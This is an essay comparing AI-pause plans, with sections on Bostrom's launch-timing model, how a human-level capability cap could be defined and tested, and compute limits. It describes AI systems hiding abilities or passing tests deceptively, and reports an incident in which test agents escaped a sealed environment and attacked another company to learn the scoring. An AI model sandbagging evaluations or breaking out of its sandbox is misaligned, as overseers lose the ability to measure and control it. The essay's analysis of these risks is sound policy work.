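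*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes Plan S, the alternative that Plan A's authors offer, as a complete and permanent halt. But in the passages it quotes from them, they prefer versions in which the world stops making frontier AI more capable, takes several years to think and plan, and then resumes. So both plans lead to superintelligence, and Plan A's authors disagree with supporters of an early halt mainly about how capable AI should become before the long wait.

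The authors prefer Plan A partly because they doubt that a deal would last. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an international deal would either dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, with each outcome about equally likely. He argues that if the deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced much more alignment research than Plan S in the same time, because it would have had better AI to do the work. If the risk of collapse were very low, he would consider the two plans close in value and Plan S possibly better.

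His estimate is also a problem for Plan A, because if the risk stayed constant, the deal would have only a 36 to 42% chance (0.60² to 0.65²) of lasting the plan's full ten years unimpaired. Lifland thinks better AI would probably help stabilise a deal, but he is not confident, because AI progress could also be destabilising.

He sees one clear advantage in Plan S's first phase, which is simpler and so harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, officials might misjudge a system and let development proceed too fast. A critic replied that Plan S would also be much easier to achieve, and pointed to human cloning as a technology the world has held back. Plan S requires a single rule, that nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour, whereas Plan A requires officials to keep judging which systems are safe while companies keep building.

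In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, another critic imagined how those judgements might go. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and academics suspect the method makes models more capable. The American agency responsible has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the method. The critic admitted that AI assistants would help such an agency but doubted they would fix its dysfunction.

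Politics may also favour the simpler plan. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thought the momentum of recent weeks pointed much more towards Plan S. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Soares, too, gives Plan S a chance of working.

Plan S has its own weakness, because it would let chip factories expand slowly under regulation. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a commenter objected that if the halt ended after decades, the world would have many more and better chips, so AI would advance much faster than it would today. The commenter would instead reduce the number of chips and ban research into more efficient ones.

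Someone else proposed destroying the factories and the machines that equip them. The world might then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild before it could train advanced AI again, and governments could use that time to revive a failed deal. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage in a world that had given up most of its computing power. The author expected such a project to gain little advantage under Plan A, because everyone would have plenty of computing power.

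### Using the time to enhance people

A long pause is more valuable if people can use it to do something that takes more than five years. Dai would prefer to pause AI and make people more intelligent in the meantime. He sees the many unsolved problems in philosophy as another reason to pause, and is puzzled that more philosophers don't make this argument. He thinks AI may produce philosophy that only looks right, so he would rather have people who are better at judging philosophy than have AI produce more of it.

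A supporter of the same idea asked the Plan A team why Plan S left it out, and compared humanity to someone facing an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. The supporter had in mind raising everyone's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points on the usual scale. The supporter argued that people would never have noticed that superintelligence was dangerous if the average IQ were 45 points lower, and would probably see options that nobody can imagine now if it were 45 points higher.

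One author replied that they had in mind a few exceptional children. Enhancing whole populations would take at least two generations, because most people would not accept the technology until the first enhanced children had grown up. This would take around 40 years even if everything went quickly, and the author thought it unlikely within 60. On Lifland's figures, again assuming constant risk, a deal would have about a 17 to 21% chance of lasting 40 years without dissolving, and only a 2 to 3% chance of lasting that long unimpaired.

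The author also doubted that smarter people would be more careful, because many of those now racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. Enhanced people might only race faster. The supporter thought most enhanced people would want to stop those who did. Neither had evidence from enhanced populations, since none exist.

Enhancing a small group would be quicker. Another participant thought that reproductive genetics could very likely add two standard deviations in the first generation. The children would still need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, so a halt of three to five years, the minimum in Lifland's preferred version of Plan S, would be too short. Lifland has said that if a deal were very stable, Plan S should probably reach superintelligence within 30 to 100 years, because other dangers would remain in the meantime. Even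 30 years would give the first enhanced researchers about five years to work.

Dai has also considered what to do if nobody can arrange a pause. He thinks good strategic advice from AI would help a lot in that case, because he has come to believe that people are as bad at strategy as they are at philosophy.

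## The case for letting superintelligent AI guide the reflection

Some people object that capping AI at human level would withhold the best advice just when people faced their most important decisions. A government might ask its human-level advisors how states should share power once AI does most of the world's work, or what rights digital minds should have. The advisors could answer about as well as a panel of good experts, but experts have never agreed on questions like these. A superintelligence might do much better, and might notice dangers that no expert would think to ask about. On this view, people should make superintelligence safe first and then deliberate with its help.

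### What superintelligent advisors could do

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could predict the consequences of decisions that affect the whole world, help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect such advisors to help, particularly when events move fast. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and believed that the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide. An advisor that could do several days of staff work in an hour would have made up for some of the time lost to such a deadline.

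But advice alone would not remove every delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a US meeting about approving a Covid vaccine, held almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better advice would not shorten the notice period, though it might persuade a government to change the rule before the next emergency.

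MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people can influence what the advisors are like. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill asks how far developers should make AI simply follow instructions, except harmful ones, and how far they should give it a virtuous character of its own. An advisor that only followed instructions would help a reckless president carry out a bad plan. An advisor with its own character might object, but its advice would then depend heavily on its makers' idea of virtue. In the discussion of the essay, MacAskill worried about partisan advisors that reinforce what their users already believe. Dai wondered what Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

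If one government had superintelligent advice and its rivals did not, it could outmanoeuvre them in negotiations, including those over how to use superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want many parties, within and across countries, to have access to the best AI.

They would not leave every problem until superintelligence arrives, even if good advisors were widely available, because some opportunities close early. The first decisions about a new technology set precedents that are hard to undo, and some institutions take years to build. People may also agree to share power more readily while nobody knows who will end up with it, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Once one country clearly leads, it has less reason to sign such an agreement. A cap could leave more time to reach one, since no country would yet have superintelligence. But people could still miss the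 chance if they used the pause only to wait for better advice.

### Handing over the philosophical work

In MacAskill's long reflection, AI supplies arguments and people judge them. A comment on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes a more radical arrangement, in which people hand AI the whole question of what to do with the universe's resources.

Proponents assume that developers have trained AIs to be at least as good as the best human philosophers at the ethical problems philosophers work on today. They argue that there is then no reason to expect these AIs to go wrong on unfamiliar problems more often than people would, because human philosophers have no special claim to the right conclusions and are more likely to make random mistakes. The AIs would also work much faster, so they could make far more progress in the few months when the important decisions had to be made.

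Finally, if superintelligent AI did not guide the reflection, the people in charge would in practice not be the best philosophers, and their reflection would fall far short of the ideal. According to the comment, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already reasons better about philosophy and starts from better values than the US president, Musk or the general public.

The comment's writer, who was thinking of starting a grant programme in this area, presented this as one of three positions, not as a settled personal view, and asked MacAskill which, if any, he held. Another of the three was that relying on AI's conclusions had a real chance, possibly above 50%, of ending in moral catastrophe. The writer agreed with Dai that the best course was to pause AI and enhance human intelligence, and wanted to know what to do if no pause was possible.

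The comparison with actual leaders is the most persuasive part of the argument. Opponents of handing over the decision cannot simply appeal to the wisdom of a society that debates for ten thousand years, because no such society exists. But the comparison supports listening to AI more than letting it decide. A president who reasons badly could take advice from a better philosopher and keep the power to refuse it. The first step also requires people to recognise when an AI has matched the best philosophers, which is difficult because they can check answers in philosophy only by their own judgement.

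The writer said that handing the reflection over to AI would work at least as well as human reflection if AI could perfectly simulate an ideal human deliberation. People would then get the conclusions they would have reached themselves, but sooner. A similar argument is that if human reflection can lead to good results, so can the same process inside an AI with human-like reasoning and moral instincts.

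Against this, a critic imagined that humans and AIs both reflect for a long time and conclude that they should pursue their own interests while cooperating with other powerful agents. The AIs would then have a reason to cooperate with people who still held power. But if people had already handed power over, the AIs would cooperate with one another and could leave humanity out. People would therefore do much worse if they gave up power before the reflection finished, even though the reasoning would be the same.

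### Bostrom's estimate of what delay costs

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, regardless of what people then use it for. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting also risks lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which suggests that people would be safe if they did not play.

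His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. For a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

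(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The large number of extra years does most of the work here. If success brought people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

When people can choose how long to wait, safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before launch, so the chance of surviving a wait of t years is s = e^(−t/40). If p is the risk of catastrophe at launch, the expected number of years is

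40 × (1 − s) + 1,400 × s × (1 − p)

The first term covers years lived during the wait, and the second covers years after launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every year. Launching immediately gives 700 expected years. Launching after four years gives about 1,231, because a person has a 90% chance of still being alive and the risk has fallen to about 3%. After ten years the risk has almost disappeared, but more than a fifth of people have died, so the total falls to about 1,099.

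The best wait depends on how quickly safety research works. These figures use the same formula and a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, as Bostrom also finds. If research is very fast, people soon have little left to gain from waiting, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths. In the second row, launching is the better choice by this way of counting even with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

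The constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. But today about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of eight billion people. At a rate close to today's, the best wait in the third row would be between five and six years.

Bostrom adds that people may care less about years in the distant future, or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, and that both usually favour waiting longer. An earlier launch is better if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off also tends to favour launching earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

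Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. In the first, developers do not yet have full AGI, so safety researchers can study only its predecessors. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not deployed it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can finally test the real system and use it in their work. After that, he expects fairly fast progress to continue for about another year, then slow for several years before becoming very slow indefinitely.

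The best plan is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and then pause, usually for months or a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also control the first phase, speeding it up would often be best. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. This argues directly against stopping at tools, because a long pause before AGI would use up years in which safety research was comparatively slow.

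Bostrom's pause resembles a stop at human level, but researchers might be studying a different system during it, because he doesn't define the line between AGI and superintelligence. If the system he has in mind is roughly at human level, his model supports a short pause there. If it is already superintelligent, researchers under a human-level cap would still be studying a predecessor, and most of the burst of progress would come after the cap was lifted.

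Human-level AI could also make a longer wait worthwhile. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because the risk of dying during that time would be no greater than the risk over less than ten years now. He thinks a large fall in death rates around the arrival of AGI is unlikely, partly because new treatments need long trials. One reader complained that he never estimates the probability of such a breakthrough, even though it would greatly change his answer. That probability is especially important under a cap like Plan A's, where human-level AIs would run laboratories.

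Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, which excludes MacAskill's main reason for a long reflection. If future generations count, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction may justify a delay of decades. Bostrom acknowledges in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. He has since told critics that he does not endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, and that the 97% figure does not show that such a risk is acceptable.

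Not all of the critics are young. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Whether people could know it was aligned

If superintelligent AI is to guide the reflection, it must be aligned, and people must have good grounds for believing that it is, since a misaligned advisor could lead them towards whatever conclusions served its own aims. Bostrom's argument requires much less, because it includes the chance of catastrophe in the calculation and so does not depend on superintelligence being safe.

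Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how difficult the second requirement is. A system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system then fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and a second to about 12%, even before any further safety work. But Bostrom notes that such tests would usually fail to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though they are better at identifying clearly terrible systems.

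The calculation also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Kokotajlo warns that a capable dangerous system could behave well in tests. If every dangerous system did so, a pass would provide no information and the average would stay at 50%. Human-level AI could try the same thing, but people would have a better chance of catching it.

Alignment in the usual sense might not be enough either. An AI that did what its user intended would give great power to someone whose values might be poor. One possible point of disagreement listed in the forum comment is whether giving ordinary people such power would have more than a 25% chance of filling the universe with more or less random values. That outcome would not be very different from a takeover by misaligned AI.

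Defenders of superintelligent guidance can reply that people can build trust in AI in stages. Some would first build AIs that people could rely on for difficult practical judgements, such as what to do about AI itself, without expecting them to work out everything humanity should value. Those AIs could then help people test more capable successors. Bostrom would also base the timing on test results, launching early if a system kept passing and waiting longer if it kept failing. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

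A second reply is that a cap only postpones the problem. Anyone who wants superintelligence will eventually have to trust one, and people will die in the meantime. But supporters of a cap can use Bostrom's way of counting too. At today's death rate, less than 1% of the people now alive would die during a one-year wait. If life after superintelligence were longer but no better, people alive today would benefit from an extra year at human level that lowered the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by one percentage point.

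## Whether a human-level limit can be defined and measured

An extra year at human level is worth having only if officials can tell when AI has reached that level. If the United States and China agreed on the limit, a regulator writing the clause that forbids anything above it would have to specify which people inspectors will compare an AI system with, on what tasks and under what conditions, and each choice would change what developers may build.

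### Which humans

The lowest candidate is the ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI to mean a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An AI limited to that level would be a poor advisor to a government, because the median person knows little about subjects such as virology or treaty law. The regulator could instead set the limit at the median worker in each occupation, so that an AI could be as good a lawyer as the typical lawyer. MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition is more demanding and requires a system to outperform 90% of skilled adults.

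Plan A's standard for top-expert-dominating AI is that it matches top human experts in basically every profession, which no person would meet. The best virologist is not also the best lawyer, and a system that matched both might notice things the two of them would miss. Genewein and colleagues say a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, so a separate ban on superintelligence might forbid it.

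*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a more systematic comparison, in which testers would assess an AI system and a sample of people on ten mental faculties and see where the system fell among the people. A regulator could set the limit at the sample's median or at its maximum, but the maximum depends on how many people take the tests. If scores are distributed like IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average and the best of 10,000 about 158. A government could therefore raise a limit set at the maximum by testing more people. According to the paper, even a highly representative sample is unlikely to cover everything people can do.

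People also become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance is therefore not a fixed standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To avoid this problem, Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with experts who have only the technology of 2010. The regulator would need a fixed date too. If inspectors compared each new system with experts who used last year's AI, the limit would rise every year without any government deciding to raise it.

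### One limit for many abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a single well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The definition uses ten of these, each worth 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

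This score is useful for measuring how close a system is to human level, but it would make a poor limit because it cannot show how far a system has gone beyond that level. Each ability earns at most 10%, so a model that proved a hundred new theorems would get the same mark for mathematics as one that had only mastered arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. *Four Phases of AGI* lists measuring general intelligence beyond the human range as an unsolved problem.

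A system with no long-term memory could also never score more than 90%, so it would count as below human level whatever else it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead in this way and recommend reporting all ten scores. They worry that people will overrate a system with a serious weakness, but a regulator also has to worry that such a system could still be dangerous.

The Levels of AGI framework, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, separates depth, or how well a system does particular tasks, from breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. The regulator would have to combine the two in one rule. Suppose testers could score ten abilities on a scale where 100 is the level of the best human expert. No such scale exists, but it shows how much depends on the wording:

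| System | Forbidden if its average exceeds 100 | Forbidden if all its abilities exceed 100 | Forbidden if any ability exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 100 in everything | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Scores 150 in nine abilities and 40 in memory | Forbidden (average 139) | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Scores 60 in nine abilities and 400 in biology | Permitted (average 94) | Permitted | Forbidden |

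Only the strictest rule stops the system with superhuman biology. It would also forbid AlphaGo, and probably every general model now in use.

Recent results show that AI's abilities are uneven. In September 2026, according to the news site QbitAI, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements, including a run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and another that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. But in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents built on a different model, and the researchers behind the questions rejected the results. People might therefore disagree about whether these systems are superhuman, depending on whether they judge them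 by their mathematics or by how well they could do a junior researcher's job.

This unevenness is also a problem for Plan A's level. If abilities keep developing at different rates, the strongest will be far beyond any expert by the time the weakest reaches expert level. Developers would have to hold back the strong abilities until then, or the governments would have to accept a system that was superhuman in many fields.

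### Speed, number and quality

The comparisons so far concern how good an AI's work is. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three ways an intellect could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together greatly outperform any present system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

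A limit on the quality of an AI's thinking would still allow it to think faster than people and run in many copies. An AI might be no better at treaty law than the best living lawyer, but if it thought a hundred times faster, it would do a year's work in under four days. The state using it could also run a million copies.

Kokotajlo's billion fast-thinking AI researchers would do 100 billion person-years of thinking a year, more than twelve times what all eight billion people alive could do if they never slept.

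Such a workforce might meet even the strict definition of superintelligence used by Genewein and colleagues, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Fifty thousand experts would put in 500,000 person-years. If the work could be divided evenly, Kokotajlo's billion AIs would match that in under three minutes. Few problems can be divided that way, because some steps must wait for others, but even a train of thought that takes one person ten years would take one of these AIs about five weeks. If the AIs coordinated as well as good human teams and did not have to wait long for experiments, they could together count as a superintelligence even though none of them was better than a human expert.

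Copies of an AI can also share knowledge in ways that human colleagues can't. Genewein and colleagues note that developers can copy an AI's memories along with its program, and that identical systems can directly share what they learn. If an advisor at one ministry learned how a rival state negotiates, its developer could give that knowledge to every other copy. Training a department of human diplomats to the same standard would take years.

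Older definitions paid more attention to speed. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an AI evaluation organisation, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, but a system scores no higher for being a thousand times faster than people. The regulator needs a maximum speed, and both definitions set only a minimum.

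In Plan A's story, governments do restrict numbers, but for a different reason. They fear that rapid economic growth will cause instability, so they limit the supply of computing power and robots and let companies trade permits. This holds growth to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo says the measure is not one of the plan's core principles, but it greatly affects how much thinking AI does during the pause. Over five years, one doubling a year would multiply the AI workforce by 32. Two doublings a year, which he considers possible without the restriction, would multiply it by 1,024.

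### Limiting the hardware

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose a limit that inspectors could check without first agreeing on what intelligence is. They would restrict an AI's memory, speed and computing hardware to make it no more capable than an average person. For example, it might perform no more operations per second than a human brain, which on Bostrom's estimate performs at most about 10¹⁷. Its working memory would be small enough to make it process information at roughly a person's pace. They also suggest building in some human biases. They call such handicaps "artificial stupidity", a term that already described the mistakes programmers add to chatbots and video-game opponents to make them seem human.

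Even in physical units, the human level is uncertain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, a factor of 100,000. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend limiting an AI's storage to much less than the upper figure, because a computer might store knowledge more efficiently than a brain. They consider more than about 10 gigabytes unsafe, since an AI with that much storage could keep all the knowledge in Wikipedia permanently available.

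The proposed 10-gigabyte limit would rule out a useful advisor. Aguirre describes modern AI models as sets of billions or trillions of numbers. At one byte each, a trillion numbers take up 1,000 gigabytes, a hundred times the limit. A government looking for help with both virology and treaty law would want an advisor that knows more than one person could remember.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that hardware limits might not be enough. An AI could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality if it had better ways of thinking. People with brains of similar size differ greatly in what they can work out in an hour. The proposal therefore assumes additional software limits that prevent this kind of superintelligence and stop the AI from altering its hardware or buying computing power online. But setting a software limit on quality is the harder part of the problem, and the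 proposal assumes it can be done.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that nobody could specify every limit of human thinking without something like human-level AI. The specification would have to cover which questions a person could answer in a given time and what answers people would be likely to give. Anyone who had all of that could imitate a person in any conversation, which they consider as hard as any problem people can solve. A regulator could use a less complete specification, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy think people can set rough limits on particular abilities without a complete one.

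### What a test result depends on

If the clause limits ability directly, inspectors will need tests, and tests designed for people may not work on machines. Psychologists have spent decades checking what their tests measure in humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this work cannot show whether the same items measure the same ability in an AI, or whether the AI's memory, tools and instructions allow a fair comparison. For example, repeating a long list of digits is hard for a person but may be trivial for a model whose input still contains the list.

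Inspectors would also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with the software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of that software as a way of hiding weaknesses. For example, a company can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by having it read a long file of notes at the start of each task, or for its unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Removing these aids makes sense when testing whether a model has human abilities, but an inspector enforcing a cap should leave them in, because users will have them.

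The software used to run a model during a test can determine whether the model exceeds a legal limit. On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. If the legal limit had been 80%, the model would have been under it in the first test and over it in the second.

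A model might also exceed the limit years after passing inspection, as people build better software for it. Kokotajlo thinks that people have barely begun to explore what they could build around existing models, and that two decades of change comparable to the arrival of the internet would follow even a complete halt today.

Falling computing costs have a similar effect. A model often does better with more computing power, so inspectors have to decide how much to spend on each test. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a million dollars when inspectors approve a model would cost about a thousand dollars five years later, near the end of Plan A's pause. If inspectors had spent only a thousand dollars on each test, they would have missed abilities that almost any company could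 afford to use by then. A strict agreement might slow the fall in costs by restricting research, but inspectors would still need to test with much larger budgets than most users have.

Some tests have become too easy for the best models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In May 2026, METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A top expert may spend a year on a project, which is about 2,000 working hours, or 125 times as long. Longer tests would take a great deal of time to prepare, since someone would have to find suitable year-long tasks and establish how long people need for them.

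A cap would also give a company whose model is slightly above the limit a reason to want a low test score, whereas developers now want high ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test questions, and suggest rephrasing the questions to catch them. Rephrasing would not expose a model trained to answer badly.

An AI that wanted to avoid restrictions could hide its abilities without being told to. Alan Turing described the method in 1950, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy recount. An examiner might try to identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, but the machine could make deliberate mistakes.

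An incident in July 2026 is evidence that AI systems will go to great lengths to influence a test result. OpenAI gave its agents a very difficult hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and they broke out and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez explained the attack as a search for the answers. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, they knew they were being scored and looked for information they were not supposed to have. An inspector therefore could not assume that a system would take a test as intended. The incident does not show that AI systems will hide their abilities, because these agents were seeking a higher score.

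These problems matter more if the human range is narrow. *Four Phases of AGI* compares it to visible light, which is a small part of the spectrum. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months. General AI may not advance in the same way, and Plan A would have it approach the limit over several years, which would give inspectors more time. But *Four Phases of AGI* describes predicting a model's abilities before training as an unsolved problem, so a developer might discover that a model was above the limit only after building it.

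Suppose a test misses one in ten systems above the limit. If developers submit twenty such systems during the pause, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A cautious regulator would allow for this by setting the legal limit well below the level thought to be dangerous. If that level is just above the best human experts, the AI advisors would have to be somewhat worse than those experts.

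### A general limit or a list of dangers

The regulator could avoid measuring general intelligence by forbidding particular dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include pandemic AI, which can design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and cyberwarfare AI, which can carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI can create markedly more advanced AI without human help.

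A list of forbidden abilities deals well with systems whose abilities are uneven. It would forbid a system that could design a pandemic even if that system was worse than a schoolchild at everything else, while a limit on average ability would permit it. The list would permit a harmless system that was far better than people at translation or geometry. Two governments that disagreed about what intelligence is might still agree about whether an AI can shut down a power grid.

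A list would miss any danger its drafters had not thought of. A system might also be dangerous because it was very good at many ordinary things that nobody would list, such as planning, negotiating and spotting other people's mistakes. A limit on general ability is meant to catch such a system. Governments could add entries as they learned more, and Kokotajlo already favours a ban on superhuman persuasion alongside Plan A's general limit. However, they would usually add an entry only after someone had recognised the danger.

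Some listed abilities are also hard to separate from the work people want advisors to do. An AI that understood viruses well enough to help design vaccines would know much of what someone would need to design a pathogen. Plan A relies on AIs to do alignment research, which requires many of the skills that developers use to make AI more capable. The definition of recursive AI permits AIs that do this research as long as they need human help, so a company could keep one engineer to approve each step and claim that its system was legal.

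Testing for these abilities is also difficult. Inspectors cannot safely ask a system to make a new pathogen, so they have to use substitutes such as virology questions, which a system might answer correctly without being able to do the laboratory work. Forbidding every system that answered them correctly would rule out good medical advisors, but waiting for proof that a system could do the laboratory work might mean acting too late.

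The two approaches would work better together. A general limit could catch broad superhuman ability, and a list could catch specialised systems below that limit. Neither would limit the number or speed of permitted systems, so those would need a separate rule.

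## Whether the limit can be held

A regulator who had defined the limit and chosen the tests would still have to make developers stop there. That would be difficult at human level, because AI that can do the work of top experts in every profession can also do the work of top AI researchers. A company that reached the limit could use a million copies of its model to develop the next one. Arms control doesn't have this problem, because missiles can't help design longer-range missiles.

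Plan A predicts that, without a deal, superintelligence would follow about two months after AI reaches the limit. On that timeline, a government that learned in January that a company had reached the limit would have until March to stop the company. No treaty with China could be negotiated that quickly, so the agreement has to exist well before AI reaches the limit.

### From human level to superintelligence

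The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion might not follow. They describe AI research as a loop. Better AI does more research, the research produces more efficient methods, and those methods produce better AI. If improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the loop slows down. Progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips only if

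return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

The paper puts the first factor at about 1, because the efficiency of AI methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 when capability means the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by about 15%.

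Recent gains appear to be smaller than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

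The margin is thin, though. The gain per point is probably increasing, and an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 15% threshold also depends on how fast methods improve. The paper's highest estimate, tenfold a year, would raise the first factor to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again.

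This is consistent with Plan A's estimate of two months. The calculation describes today's AI, which still depends on human researchers, whereas the two months begin when AI can do all of their work. Hardware might still slow progress at that point. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers would have to share the same machines to run their experiments.

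AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until AI could improve the other process too.

Even a brief acceleration in AI progress could defeat a cap on general ability. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to begin in work that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. A model might therefore be designing its successor while still mediocre at law or diplomacy. Inspectors who waited for the model to match experts in every profession would act too late.

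### Limiting computing power

Aguirre, MIRI's team and Plan A all rely on limits on compute, which is easier to count than intelligence. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s, one of Nvidia's AI chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might spend 40% of that capacity on useful work. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the company would use

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

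An inspector can check these numbers fairly directly. Sales records show how many chips the company has, its electricity use shows roughly how heavily it uses them, and monitoring devices could record what kind of computation they run.

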